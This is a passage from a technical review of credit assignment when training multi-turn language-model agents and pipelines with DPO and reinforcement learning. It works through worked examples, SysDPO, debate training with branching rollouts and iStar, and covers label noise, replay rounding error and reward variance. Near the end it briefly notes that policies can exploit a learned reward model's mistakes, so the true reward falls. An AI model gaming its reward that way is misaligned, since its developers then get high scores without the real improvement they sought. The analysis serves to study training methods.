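The rest of the derivation goes through as before, but the intermediate values no longer cancel completely. Over a whole trajectory the return is

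$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)=V^*(s_0)+\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+\sum_t L^*_t,\qquad L^*_t=V^*(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')\mid s_t,a_t\big].$$

$L^*_t$ is Pan and Schölkopf's luck term, with values under the best policy in place of the current one. It averages zero for every state and action, because it is a value minus its own mean. A preference pair, however, contains two particular trajectories, each with its own luck. If $\hat r$ is the implicit reward of the policy's own text, the difference between the two returns is

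$$R(\tau_w)-R(\tau_l)=\big[\hat r(\tau_w)-\hat r(\tau_l)\big]+\Big[\sum_t L^{*,w}_t-\sum_t L^{*,l}_t\Big].$$

The luck term remains after the starting value cancels. The DPO loss omits this term (the second bracket), so it attributes the whole preference to what the policy wrote.

In the plan example, if a frozen second model writes the answer with the same success rates as before, the trained model chooses only the plan. The values after plans A and B are then 0.8 and 0.5, and at $\beta=1$ the starting value is $\log(0.5e^{0.8}+0.5e^{0.5})=0.661$.

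| Trajectory | Implicit credit of plan | Luck | Reward minus starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, right answer | +0.139 | +0.200 | +0.339 |
| Plan A, wrong answer | +0.139 | −0.800 | −0.661 |
| Plan B, right answer | −0.161 | +0.500 | +0.339 |
| Plan B, wrong answer | −0.161 | −0.500 | −0.661 |

The best policy writes plan A 57.4% of the time, and DPO comes close with enough pairs. When one text uses plan A and the other plan B, annotators prefer the text with plan A 56.9% of the time, and the loss is lowest for a policy that also writes plan A 56.9% of the time. In this example, luck mostly adds noise to the labels and biases the result only slightly.

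Larger differences in reward can make the bias serious. Suppose a bold image prompt produces a picture with a reward of 10 in 30% of draws and 0 otherwise, while a plain prompt always produces a picture with a reward of 2. The bold prompt has the higher expected reward, 3 against 2. If the reference policy chose each prompt equally often, the best policy at $\beta=1$ would choose the bold one 73% of the time. But the plain prompt's picture wins 62% of the comparisons, because most of the bold prompt's pictures have a reward of 0. DPO would therefore choose the bold prompt only 38% of the time.

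DPO goes wrong here because the Bradley-Terry formula turns a lead of 8 and a lead of 80 into nearly the same preference. Luck that averages to zero in the reward therefore no longer does so in the preferences. Reinforcement learning averages the rewards, so it would favour the bold prompt, provided the reward model had learned that the good picture's reward is 10. DPO can get the same result if developers generate several pictures per prompt and compare their average rewards.

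### Trained writers and frozen writers

Later text counts as an action if training changes the model that writes it, and as transition noise otherwise. If one DPO loss trains both the planner and the answerer, the two form a single policy, so the loss includes the answer's log-ratio and there is no luck term. If the answerer is frozen, it assigns every token the same probability in the trained system as in the reference system, so its log-ratio is zero and including its text in the loss makes no difference.

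Self-play falls between these cases. The opponent is a copy of the trained model, but when a preference pair compares one side's speeches, the other side's speeches count as outside text. The opponent also changes from one round of training to the next. Zhang uses the term "agent coupling" for this kind of dependence, in which one agent's message changes what another agent does. Of the 42 credit assignment methods that Zhang examined in full, 24 explicitly address the problem that the same text can lead to different next states, and only 7 address coupling.

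### Conversations of unequal length

Some multi-turn methods change the DPO loss itself. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) replaces the usual drift penalty with one on the state-action occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$. This is how often a policy $\pi$ reaches state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, with later turns discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per turn. An action is one whole turn by the agent. The method, DMPO, then writes the reward as

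$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)}+\beta\log Z.$$

The occupancy measure includes the probability of every outside reply so far. Developers usually don't know these probabilities, but they are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. In Rafailov and colleagues' derivation for whole replies, the constant $Z$ appears once per reply and cancels between two replies to the same prompt. Here it appears once per turn, so it cancels only if the two conversations have the same number of turns.

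DMPO removes it by adjusting each conversation for its length $T$. The result is the DPO loss with a weight on each turn's log-ratio:

$$\phi(t,T)=\gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^{T}},\qquad t=0,\dots,T-1.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the three turns of a conversation get weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.30. The first turn gets the most weight because it affects how often the policy reaches every later state. The last turn always gets the least, even when it contains the answer.

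*SDPO* (2025), a method for dialogue, argues that DMPO counts the discount factor twice. It avoids the length problem by taking a segment with the same number of rounds from each conversation, starting at a turn where something went wrong, so the constants cancel without any adjustment.

DMPO's choice of penalty causes the length problem. With the ordinary penalty on each action, the only constant is the starting value, which cancels regardless of length. If a segment stops before the end of the conversation, the value of what could follow it also remains in the comparison, as it does with step pairs.

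Neither change removes the luck term, because the effects of outside replies on the outcome don't cancel between two conversations, even though the probabilities of those replies cancel between the policy and the reference. DMPO's formula also assumes that training can adjust the occupancy measure freely. Suppose the trained model writes a plan, receives an answer from a frozen model, and submits that answer. The formula then requires right answers after plan A to become more common relative to wrong ones, but the frozen model keeps that ratio at four to one whatever the policy does.

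### Training a whole pipeline on its final output

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO*, avoid the luck term by training every component. They begin with an example of poor coordination. They asked GPT-4 for three images of a cat getting progressively angrier, which the image generator DALL-E would draw. GPT-4 wrote captions for a calm cat, a slightly irritated one and a very angry one. DALL-E followed each caption accurately, but the images didn't show a clear progression. Another attempt, with different captions, produced one that did.

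Their method, SysDPO, represents a system as a graph in which each output depends only on its inputs. If a language model $\psi$ turns a request $x$ into captions $y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$, and an image model $\phi$ draws picture $z_i$ from caption $y_i$, the probability of everything the system produces is

$$p(y,z\mid x)=p_\psi(y\mid x)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_\phi(z_i\mid y_i).$$

Putting this into the DPO loss gives

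$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y^w,z^w)-\hat r(y^l,z^l)\big)\right],\qquad \hat r(y,z)=\beta\log\frac{p_\psi(y\mid x)}{p_{\bar\psi}(y\mid x)}+\sum_i\beta\log\frac{p_\phi(z_i\mid y_i)}{p_{\bar\phi}(z_i\mid y_i)},$$

where the bars mark the frozen reference models. One label on the final pictures trains both components, and no gradient has to pass through the captions. The captions and the pictures in a pair share a single weight, as the tokens of a reply do in ordinary DPO. An image model's exact probabilities are out of reach, so Wang and colleagues minimise an upper bound on this loss.

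They tested the method on requests for three images in which some attribute, such as brightness, increases. A scoring program gave the images attribute scores $a_1,a_2,a_3$ between 0 and 1, and the preferred series was the one with the higher

$$q=a_3-a_1-\Big|a_2-\frac{a_1+a_3}{2}\Big|,$$

which rewards a large, even rise. They trained an 8B Llama 3 model and Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 6,000 pairs.

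| System | Average $q$ | Images in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.20 | 32% |
| Best of four series, no training | 0.16 | 67% |
| Training only the image model | −0.03 | 38% |
| Training only the language model | 0.23 | 65% |
| Training both | 0.25 | 73% |

Better captions account for most of the improvement. Training the language model alone gave 33 of the 41 points, even though the images generated after each caption were then treated as transition noise. That noise evidently didn't prevent learning in this task, where a program labelled the pairs consistently and a caption largely determines how bright or cold its picture looks. Drawing four series and keeping the best did slightly better on order than training only the captions, but it requires running the scoring program every time someone uses the system.

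### Does the best system give the captions any credit?

Wang and colleagues prove that the best solution to the SysDPO loss is "perfectly aligned". By this they mean that the odds of annotators preferring one final output to another equal the ratio of the two outputs' probabilities, raised to the power $\beta$. The theorem assumes that the labels depend only on the final output, that the training data could contain any combination of intermediate and final outputs, and that the reference is uniform, so every possible output starts out equally likely. The best system then satisfies

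$$p^*(y,z\mid x)\propto e^{r(x,z)/\beta}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $y$, so every intermediate text is equally likely, and the final component produces good outputs whatever text it receives. Wang and colleagues also interpret their proof to mean that the optimal model achieves alignment no matter which intermediate output it gets. In this solution, every intermediate text has an implicit reward of exactly zero, even a caption of random letters.

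The plan example shows where credit comes from when the reference isn't uniform. If the reference policy gave right and wrong answers equally often after both plans, the value at $\beta=1$ would be 0.620 after either plan, and neither would get any credit. The credits of $+0.115$ and $-0.130$ arise because the reference policy answers better after plan A. In general, the best joint system writes an intermediate text with probability

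$$p^*(y\mid x)\propto p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[e^{r(x,z)/\beta}\big],$$

so a text gains probability to the extent that the reference system already does well after it.

The theorem also requires components that can reach the optimum, and the captioning system's can't. Its image model receives one caption at a time and never receives the request, so only the captions can relate its three pictures to the request and to each other. This is consistent with the large gain from training the component that writes the captions. The theorem is only about final outputs, so evidence that SysDPO credits intermediate text sensibly has to come from experiments like this one.

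### Crediting drafts that the data don't contain

Most preference datasets contain only prompts and final replies, so they have no intermediate text to put into the factorised loss. Wang and colleagues' second version, SysDPO-Sampling, considers several possible intermediate texts. Suppose one language model writes a draft $y$ and another uses the question and the draft to write the reply $z$. The probability of a reply is a sum over all drafts, which they approximate with a few likely, distinct drafts $y^1,\dots,y^k$:

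$$p_\theta(z\mid x)\approx\sum_{\alpha=1}^{k}p_{\psi_1}(y^\alpha\mid x)\,p_{\psi_2}(z\mid x,y^\alpha).$$

This sum takes the place of the reply's probability in the ordinary DPO loss, and the first model writes new drafts after every update.

Taking the gradient shows how much credit each draft receives. Let $w_\alpha(z)$ be draft $\alpha$'s share of the sum for reply $z$. The loss then changes the draft's log-probability in proportion to

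$$w_\alpha(z^w)-w_\alpha(z^l).$$

A draft becomes more likely if it accounts for more of the preferred reply's probability than of the rejected reply's. In the plan example, plan A's share is $0.40/0.65=0.62$ for the right answer and $0.10/0.35=0.29$ for the wrong one, so its credit is the difference, $+0.33$. Plan B's is $-0.33$. Every pair with one right and one wrong answer gives this result, so a plan can't benefit from preceding a lucky answer.

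This only works if we can compute the probability of a given reply from the final writer after each draft, which we can't do for a search engine or a human opponent. Long replies are also a problem. If a 200-token reply is 5% more likely per token after one draft than after another, it is about 17,000 times more likely overall, so one draft will take nearly the whole share. If the same draft does so for both the preferred and the rejected reply, the two shares cancel and no draft gets credit.

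Wang and colleagues tested this version with two copies of Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat that didn't share weights. They used GPT-4-Turbo to compare each system's replies to 193 held-out instructions with the dataset's preferred replies and with those of the untrained two-model system.

| Training | Win rate against the dataset's replies (%) | Win rate against the untrained system (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | – |
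| Each model separately with DPO | 16.6 | 57.3 |
| SysDPO, first model only | 16.0 | 60.4 |
| SysDPO, second model only | 18.1 | 63.9 |
| SysDPO, both models | 19.8 | 66.4 |

Training the first model alone helped, so a label on the final reply can be useful for training the model that writes the draft. However, the win rates in the first column are based on 193 instructions, so they have standard errors of about 2.5 to 3 points. The gain over the untrained system is convincing in the second column, but the lead over separate training is only suggestive in both columns.

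Two drafts seemed to be enough. In a further test, when a search procedure kept the drafts different from one another, the win rate against the untrained system was 68.5% with two drafts and 68.2% with four. With ordinary random sampling, it was 66.0% to 67.0% with two to five drafts. These differences are well within the margin of error. In a system where two models answered independently and a third combined their answers, the trained version had a 58% win rate against the untrained one.

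### Branching rollouts in debate training

In a debate, the trained debater doesn't write its opponent's replies. Arnesen and colleagues handle this by playing each debate out several ways. Each debate has two turns, and in each turn both debaters speak without seeing the other's speech for that turn. The researchers choose one side of each debate at random as the target. Whenever the target speaks, the model writes two alternative speeches. The other side writes one, which both branches share.

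The debate splits into two versions after the first turn, one for each opening speech. Each version continues separately and splits again at the target's closing speech, giving the judge four complete debates to score. These yield three preference pairs, one of openings and one of closings for each opening. A closing speech's score is the judge's confidence at the end of its debate. An opening speech appears in two debates, so its score is the average of the judge's confidence in each.

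Suppose the two debates that begin with opening X end with confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, and the two that begin with opening Y end with 0.6 and 0.5. The openings score 0.70 and 0.55. Arnesen and colleagues turn two scores $C_0$ and $C_1$ into a target preference,

$$P(y_0\succ y_1)=\sigma\big(7(C_0-C_1)\big),$$

which gives opening X a target of 74%. The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the preference that the implicit rewards predict:

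$$-P\,\log\sigma(\hat r_0-\hat r_1)-(1-P)\,\log\sigma(\hat r_1-\hat r_0).$$

They add a small term that raises the probability of the better speech, which works against likelihood displacement.

Ordinary DPO would set $P$ to 1 even if the openings' scores differed by only 0.01. With one or two endings per speech, such small gaps are mostly luck, so the soft target keeps $P$ close to 50%. After one round of training, models that learned from soft targets based on the logarithm or the log-odds of the confidence beat the ordinary DPO model in 67% and 71% of debates, respectively. The version that used the confidence directly beat both by a narrow margin.

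Branching removes only some of the luck. Zhang proves that comparing two actions from the same restored state gives an unbiased estimate of their difference in expected reward, as long as everything that follows obeys the same rules. Branching rollouts meet this condition for a given opponent and judge. Two closing speeches also face the same opposing closing, so the opponent's choice of words can't favour one by chance. It can favour one of two opening speeches, because the opponent writes a new closing for each. The two debates that score an opening use the same opposing closing, so averaging them reduces the luck from the debater's own closing and the judge's reading of it, but not the luck from the opponent's closing.

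Arnesen and colleagues collected 7,512 pairs per round, three for each side of 1,252 questions. They ran two rounds, then restarted from the pre-DPO model and trained the final model on the pairs from both. Some of its training pairs therefore reflect how speeches fared against an older, weaker opponent. Against checkpoints from the whole run, the win rate rose from 31% before DPO to 67% after it, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

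Having an opponent also affected what the model learned. After debate training, its speeches contained 96% more quoted text from the story. Arnesen and colleagues used the same method to train a model that argued alone, and its speeches contained 70% less quoted text, although this change was barely significant. The judge became no more accurate when judging this model.

These results show that DPO with branching can train debaters, but they are a weak test of how it assigns credit across turns. The judge was as accurate after one-turn debates as after two-turn debates, and Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that rebuttals influenced the judge. If the closings hardly matter, an opening's value depends mainly on the opening itself, so it is easy to credit.

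The compute needed to branch at every turn also grows quickly. A debate with $n$ turns requires $2^n$ endings, or 4 for two turns and 1,024 for ten. An agent with 64 turns would need a sparser scheme. Kenton and colleagues avoid this growth by giving a solver's rebuttal and its original solution the same reward.

### Step rewards learned from whole trajectories

iStar, the method in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, uses DPO to train a scorer and reinforcement learning to train the policy. It needs no extra rollouts from intermediate points. Each training step has four parts:

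1. The current policy attempts each task eight times.
2. A program or a judge model scores the outcomes, and the method pairs better attempts with worse ones.
3. A separate network $\pi_\phi$, the implicit process reward model, learns from these pairs with the DPO loss. The loss covers only the agent's own text and leaves out the environment's replies.
4. The network scores every turn, and the policy learns from those scores together with the outcomes.

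The reward for turn $a_t$, given the observations $o_{1:t}$ so far, is

$$r_\phi(a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t\mid o_{1:t},x)},$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the latest copy of the policy. A turn includes both the agent's reasoning and the action it chose, such as clicking on a product. For attempt $i$ with outcome $R_i$, the advantage is

$$A(a^i_t)=\frac{R_i-\mu_R}{\sigma_R}+\alpha\,\frac{r_\phi(a^i_t)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r}.$$

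The first term uses the mean and standard deviation of the eight attempts' outcomes, and the second uses those of the scores for all their turns. The first term is the same throughout an attempt, as in GRPO. The second depends only on the turn's own score, much like GAE at $\lambda=0$, so it doesn't include random variation in later turns.

The paper claims that its loss is equivalent to a Bradley-Terry model in which each trajectory's total is the sum of its step rewards. That sum has no term for luck, so the claim is exact only when the agent's action determines the environment's reply. Among the paper's tests, this holds for VisualSokoban, a puzzle where the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and roughly for WebShop, a simulated online shop. In SOTOPIA, the agent talks to another language model whose replies are random, so the missing term matters.

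An earlier version of the work, *Online Process Reward Leanning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), makes a stronger claim, presenting a theorem that the step rewards are potential-based shaping and therefore leave the best policies unchanged. But by the theorem's own equation, the step rewards add up over a trajectory to the trajectory's reward plus other terms, rather than cancelling as shaping rewards do. One of those terms compares the original reference model with the current policy, and the proof removes it by a substitution that doesn't make the two equal. The published version doesn't include the theorem.

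The main results, averaged over three training runs of 7B models, were:

| Method | WebShop, success (%) | VisualSokoban, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| RLOO, outcome only | 77.4 | 86.3 |
| PRIME, token-level implicit rewards | 81.5 | – |
| GiGPO, compares actions taken in identical states | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 | 91.7 |

iStar's lead on VisualSokoban is more convincing than its lead on WebShop, because VisualSokoban scores varied by only about one point between runs for both RLOO and iStar. On WebShop, iStar leads GiGPO by 2.4 points, but scores varied by about 3 or 4 points between runs. iStar also trained faster, reaching RLOO's WebShop score in about half as many steps.

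In single runs on WebShop, giving the scores to individual tokens instead of whole turns lowered the success rate from 89.1% to 82.0%. Adding the step rewards to the outcome before computing advantages also lowered it, from 89.1% to 81.3%. The gain over training on outcomes alone, which reached 76.6%, depended heavily on $\alpha$. Success fell to 79.7% when $\alpha$ was halved from 1 to 0.5, and to 78.1% when it was doubled.

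Gains were smaller where another speaker's text came in between. In the hard SOTOPIA scenarios, a judge model scored how well a Llama 3.1 8B agent achieved its goals, from 0 to 10. Adding iStar to GRPO raised the score from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper reports these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

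SOTOPIA has also been used to compare DPO directly with GRPO for training the policy itself. When the agent talked to itself in the hard scenarios, DPO on whole conversations scored 6.40 with a fixed dataset and 6.68 with new pairs from the current policy. GRPO scored 7.92 without any step rewards. One likely reason for the gap is that the DPO runs ignored the size of the outcome scores. The comparison doesn't isolate this cause, because the DPO runs also started from a model with extra fine-tuning.

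### A local reward for each component

Another option is to give each component its own reward model. Wang and colleagues mention a concurrent method, Optimas (Wu and others, 2025), that optimises pipelines with these local reward models. Wang and colleagues argue that preferences about a whole system don't simply break down into preferences about its components. This is true for an annotator who sees only a caption and has to guess what the image model will do with it. But if the other components stay fixed, every caption has a definite expected reward, which a model could learn to predict.

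To assign credit correctly, a local reward has to rank a component's outputs by how well the whole system does on average after each one, which makes it an estimate of the value after that output. With the frozen answerer from the plan example, plans A and B should get local rewards of 0.8 and 0.5. A planner could train on these scores without running the answerer on every new plan, and averaging over many past outcomes would remove most of the effect of luck. SysDPO doesn't need a value estimate, but each label in its factorised loss comes from one complete run of the system.

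A local reward goes out of date when a later component changes. If the answerer became so much better at using plan B that B was now the better plan, a planner still training on the old scores would keep moving towards plan A. A pipeline that trains all its components at once therefore has to keep refitting its local rewards.

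## Reward noise and unstable training

Even when plan A succeeds more often than plan B, a training score or preference pair can favour plan B. The policy may by chance have written a poor answer after plan A, which is likely when each plan gets only a few rollouts. A judge may give different verdicts on the same answer, or an annotator may mark the wrong text as better. In a pipeline, the outcome may depend on a web page or another model's reply, which is transition noise. A retry from plan A may also not restore exactly the state the model was in.

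More rollouts average out bad luck. They don't help against a judge who consistently prefers the way plan B's answers look.

### How often plan B comes out ahead

Suppose a developer runs each plan the same number of times and prefers the one with the higher success rate. With one rollout each, the developer prefers plan B one time in ten, when its answer is right and plan A's is wrong.

| Rollouts per plan | A ahead | Tie | B ahead | B's share of untied comparisons |
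|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 56% | 33% | 11% | 16% |
| 8 | 85% | 9% | 6% | 6% |

A second rollout makes the wrong ranking slightly more common, because it breaks many of the ties. If the developer discards ties, the last column is the share of wrong labels in the data.

These plans' success rates are also unusually far apart. If plan B succeeded 77% of the time instead of 50%, the gap would reach twice its standard error after about 1,500 rollouts of each plan instead of 18.

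### What single-rollout pairs teach DPO

Now suppose the developer gives each plan one rollout, discards the ties and trains DPO on the remaining pairs. Plan A wins 80% of these pairs, so the loss is lowest when plan A's implicit reward exceeds plan B's by $\log(0.8/0.2)=\log 4\approx1.39$, even though the plans' values differ by only 0.30.

In general, if the plans succeed with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, DPO learns the gap in log-odds:

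$$\log\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_B(1-p_A)}=\log\frac{p_A}{1-p_A}-\log\frac{p_B}{1-p_B}.$$

At $\beta=1$, with a reference policy that picks each plan half the time, the trained policy writes plan A 80% of the time. A gap of 0.30 would give 57%.

Extra rollouts produce fewer wrong labels but widen this gap further. The gap is 1.63 with two rollouts per plan and 2.72 with eight, because the better plan wins more reliably while its value stays the same. Log-odds also exaggerate differences between plans that nearly always succeed. Success rates of 99% and 98% are 0.70 apart in log-odds, while 55% and 50% are only 0.20 apart.

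Soft labels fix most of this. If the developer keeps the ties and gives each pair the target $\sigma(R_A-R_B)$, where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two rewards, the targets average 0.569 even with single rollouts, and DPO learns a gap of 0.28. Reinforcement learning doesn't need this correction, because it averages the rewards directly.

### Judges and annotators who make mistakes

Wrong labels are common in real preference data. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published estimates of how often labels disagree with a more trusted source, such as domain experts. On one chat benchmark, the rate was 19–37% for crowd workers and 15–34% for AI judges. On summaries of Reddit posts, it was 22% for AI judges and 21–27% for reward models.

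Random mistakes shrink the measured difference between plans without reversing it. If a judge reverses the correct verdict on 10% of answers, the measured success rates become 0.74 and 0.50, so the gap falls from 0.30 to 0.24. The developer then needs about 31 rollouts of each plan instead of 18. Sampling several verdicts on each answer, as Kenton and colleagues do in debate training, reduces this noise without requiring new answers.

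A consistent error by the judge can reverse the ranking of two plans. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of plan B's wrong answers because they are neatly laid out, but rejects all of plan A's wrong answers. Plan B then scores 0.85 and plan A scores 0.80. More rollouts only make the developer more confident in the wrong plan.

### When a log can't show even the sign of credit

Zhang's survey gives two propositions about when comparing outcomes measures causal credit. One, which underlies branching debates, is that running a step and a substitute from the same restored state, under the same rules afterwards, gives an unbiased estimate of the difference in outcome. Using the same random numbers in both branches can change how noisy the estimate is without biasing it.

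The state has to include everything that affects the outcome, such as a tool's memory or the current version of a web page. Nobody can return to that state using old logs, but comparing logged outcomes is still valid if both of the steps being compared sometimes occur from the same recorded state, and if the choice between them had nothing to do with how well each would have turned out.

The other proposition shows what can happen when the log leaves part of the state out. Suppose an agent answers questions with either a search engine or a database. A status message tells it which one to use, each with probability 1/2, and it always obeys. The log records the tool and the result but not the message, and every attempt succeeds. Here are two worlds that would produce this log:

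| Missing message | Tool used | Result | Other tool, first world | Other tool, second world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Use search" | Search | Success | Database would fail | Database would succeed |
| "Use the database" | Database | Success | Search would succeed | Search would fail |

In the first world, search always works and the database works half the time, so choosing search raises the chance of success by 1/2. In the second world, choosing search lowers it by 1/2. No method, including reward model training and DPO, can distinguish these worlds using only the log, even with more of the same data.

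The problem in the example arises because the agent acted on something the log omits. It doesn't arise if a policy samples its plan from the logged text alone, because its choice is then random given that text. It is more likely in logs of human work and logs of agents with unrecorded memory. Of the 42 methods Zhang examined in full, 19 explicitly address situations that nobody can replay exactly.

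### Feeding the same text back

Even a model's own reply is hard to replay exactly. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache. Feeding the text back would recreate these results in exact arithmetic, but computers round, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. That order changes with the number of requests the hardware handles together, and with whether the model reads the text in one block or writes it token by token.

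In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) measured the effect on grade-school mathematics problems. At points where the model was nearly undecided between two tokens, Matteson sampled several continuations from each and defined the chosen token's credit as the difference between its success rate and the runner-up's. Matteson calculated this credit three times with the same random seeds, twice from the stored cache and once after clearing the cache and feeding the text back in. For tokens with non-zero credit in at least one run, the table shows how often the credit changed between positive, zero and negative relative to the first run.

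| Model | Continuations per token | Cache reused (%) | Text fed back (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 15.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 10.4 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 23.0 | 36.8 |
| GRPO-trained 7B model | 4 | 9.1 | 35.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 | 20.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, batch-invariant kernels | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Batch-invariant kernels are low-level routines that always add numbers in the same order. They removed the disagreement completely, which is strong evidence that rounding caused it.

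Most of the changes were to or from zero. In the first row, feeding the text back reversed the sign of the credit for only 3.9% of tokens, compared with 1.1% when the cache was reused. The average credit changed by only −0.011, with a 95% interval that includes zero.

This noise is probably minor in training compared with the noise from ordinary sampling. Training draws new random numbers for every rollout, whereas Matteson held them fixed. In the plan example with four rollouts per plan, two independent estimates of the difference in credit between plan A and plan B have different signs 44% of the time, even without rounding error.

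Replay noise matters more to studies that pick out individual "critical" tokens. Matteson selected tokens with credit of at least 0.5 in either direction. Of the tokens selected in either the first run or the run with the text fed back, 68% were selected in both. When the cache was reused instead, the overlap with the first run was 84%. Matteson didn't repeat the run that fed the text back, so we don't know how much two such runs would differ.

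### Sampling and training with different probabilities

Rounding is more serious when it makes the policy that generates the text differ from the policy that training updates. Large reinforcement learning systems use one program to generate replies quickly and another to calculate gradients. Even with identical weights, the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token.

In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) built a generator whose probabilities match the training program's exactly, then compared it with vLLM, a widely used generator. The average difference in a token's log-probability was small, but for a few tokens it was close to 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

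A 30B Qwen3 model trained by REINFORCE with vLLM improved until step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the matched generator, the reward kept rising and reached 0.753. In GRPO runs with a 1.7B model, the reward stayed near 0.93 with the matched generator but fell to about 0.4 with vLLM, and in one of two versions it later collapsed to nearly zero. In that version, the average divergence between the old and new policies, which is the usual warning sign, stayed close to normal for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling.

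In the first ten steps of a run on grade-school problems, updates moved the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens in the wrong direction with vLLM and none with the matched generator.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show why small differences can add up instead of cancelling. After a given piece of text, let $q$ be the generator's distribution over the next token, $p_\theta$ the training program's, $a$ the expected advantage after the token, and $s=\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$. The average update splits into two parts:

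$$\mathbb{E}_q[a\,s]=\mathbb{E}_q[a]\,\mathbb{E}_q[s]+\mathrm{Cov}_q(a,s),\qquad \mathbb{E}_q[s]=-\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[q\,\|\,p_\theta].$$

When $q$ and $p_\theta$ match, the average of $s$ is zero and only the covariance term remains, which favours better tokens over worse ones. When they differ, the drift term also moves $p_\theta$ towards $q$ where the expected advantage is positive and away from $q$ where it is negative.

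This bias depends on the intermediate text. In the plan example with a baseline of 0.65, advantages average zero for the prompt as a whole, but they average $+0.15$ after plan A and $-0.15$ after plan B. Training therefore pushes the model towards the generator's rounding errors in answers that follow plan A and away from them in answers that follow plan B. The push away has no natural stopping point, because two distributions can always get further apart.

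Mismatch also arises when the generator uses old weights. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. One generator stored numbers at low precision, and another kept the initial weights throughout. They tried two corrections. Importance sampling multiplies each token's update by $p_\theta/q$, capped at 2. Score centring subtracts the generator's average $s$, which removes the drift. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

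| Correction | Low-precision generator | Out-of-date generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centring | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |
| No mismatch to correct | 46.5 | 46.5 |

Rounding errors stay about the same size during training, so removing the drift is enough. Old weights are worse than rounding errors because the gap grows with every update, and the error in each update widens it further. Even the best correction recovered only part of the loss. With only 64 test puzzles, differences of a few points mean little, but the differences here are much larger.

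Correcting single tokens is also incomplete because, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, each token's ratio corrects its probability given the preceding text but not the probability of that text. Answers that follow plan A are therefore weighted by how often the generator writes plan A, even if the trained policy now writes it less often.

DPO avoids the drift because its loss compares the trained policy with the reference policy and has no term for how likely the generator was to write either text. Differences between the two programs therefore don't bias the loss in this way.

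### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Too little variation in the reward can also hold up learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which measures how much a reward model's scores differ between the policy's own replies to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

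Raising the expected reward by a fixed amount provably takes time of at least order $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. This bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's own, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. For instance, a model that gives right answers 1.00 and wrong answers 0.99 has perfect accuracy, but if two plans' chances of leading to a right answer differ by 30 percentage points, their expected scores differ by only 0.003.

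To test this, they trained Pythia 2.8B with RLOO, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. These are four of the rewards they used, on a common scale:

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on the dataset's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the policy's replies | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Model trained on the dataset's replies | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
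| Perfect ranking with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The true reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the reward model that ranked replies perfectly but compressed their scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's replies, though this covers only a handful of models.

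Accuracy mattered more as training continued. The true reward levelled off sooner with the learned models, and it could then fall as the policy exploited their mistakes. Summing step scores can cause the same kind of collapse, but faster. In another comparison, of public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward didn't rise to match.

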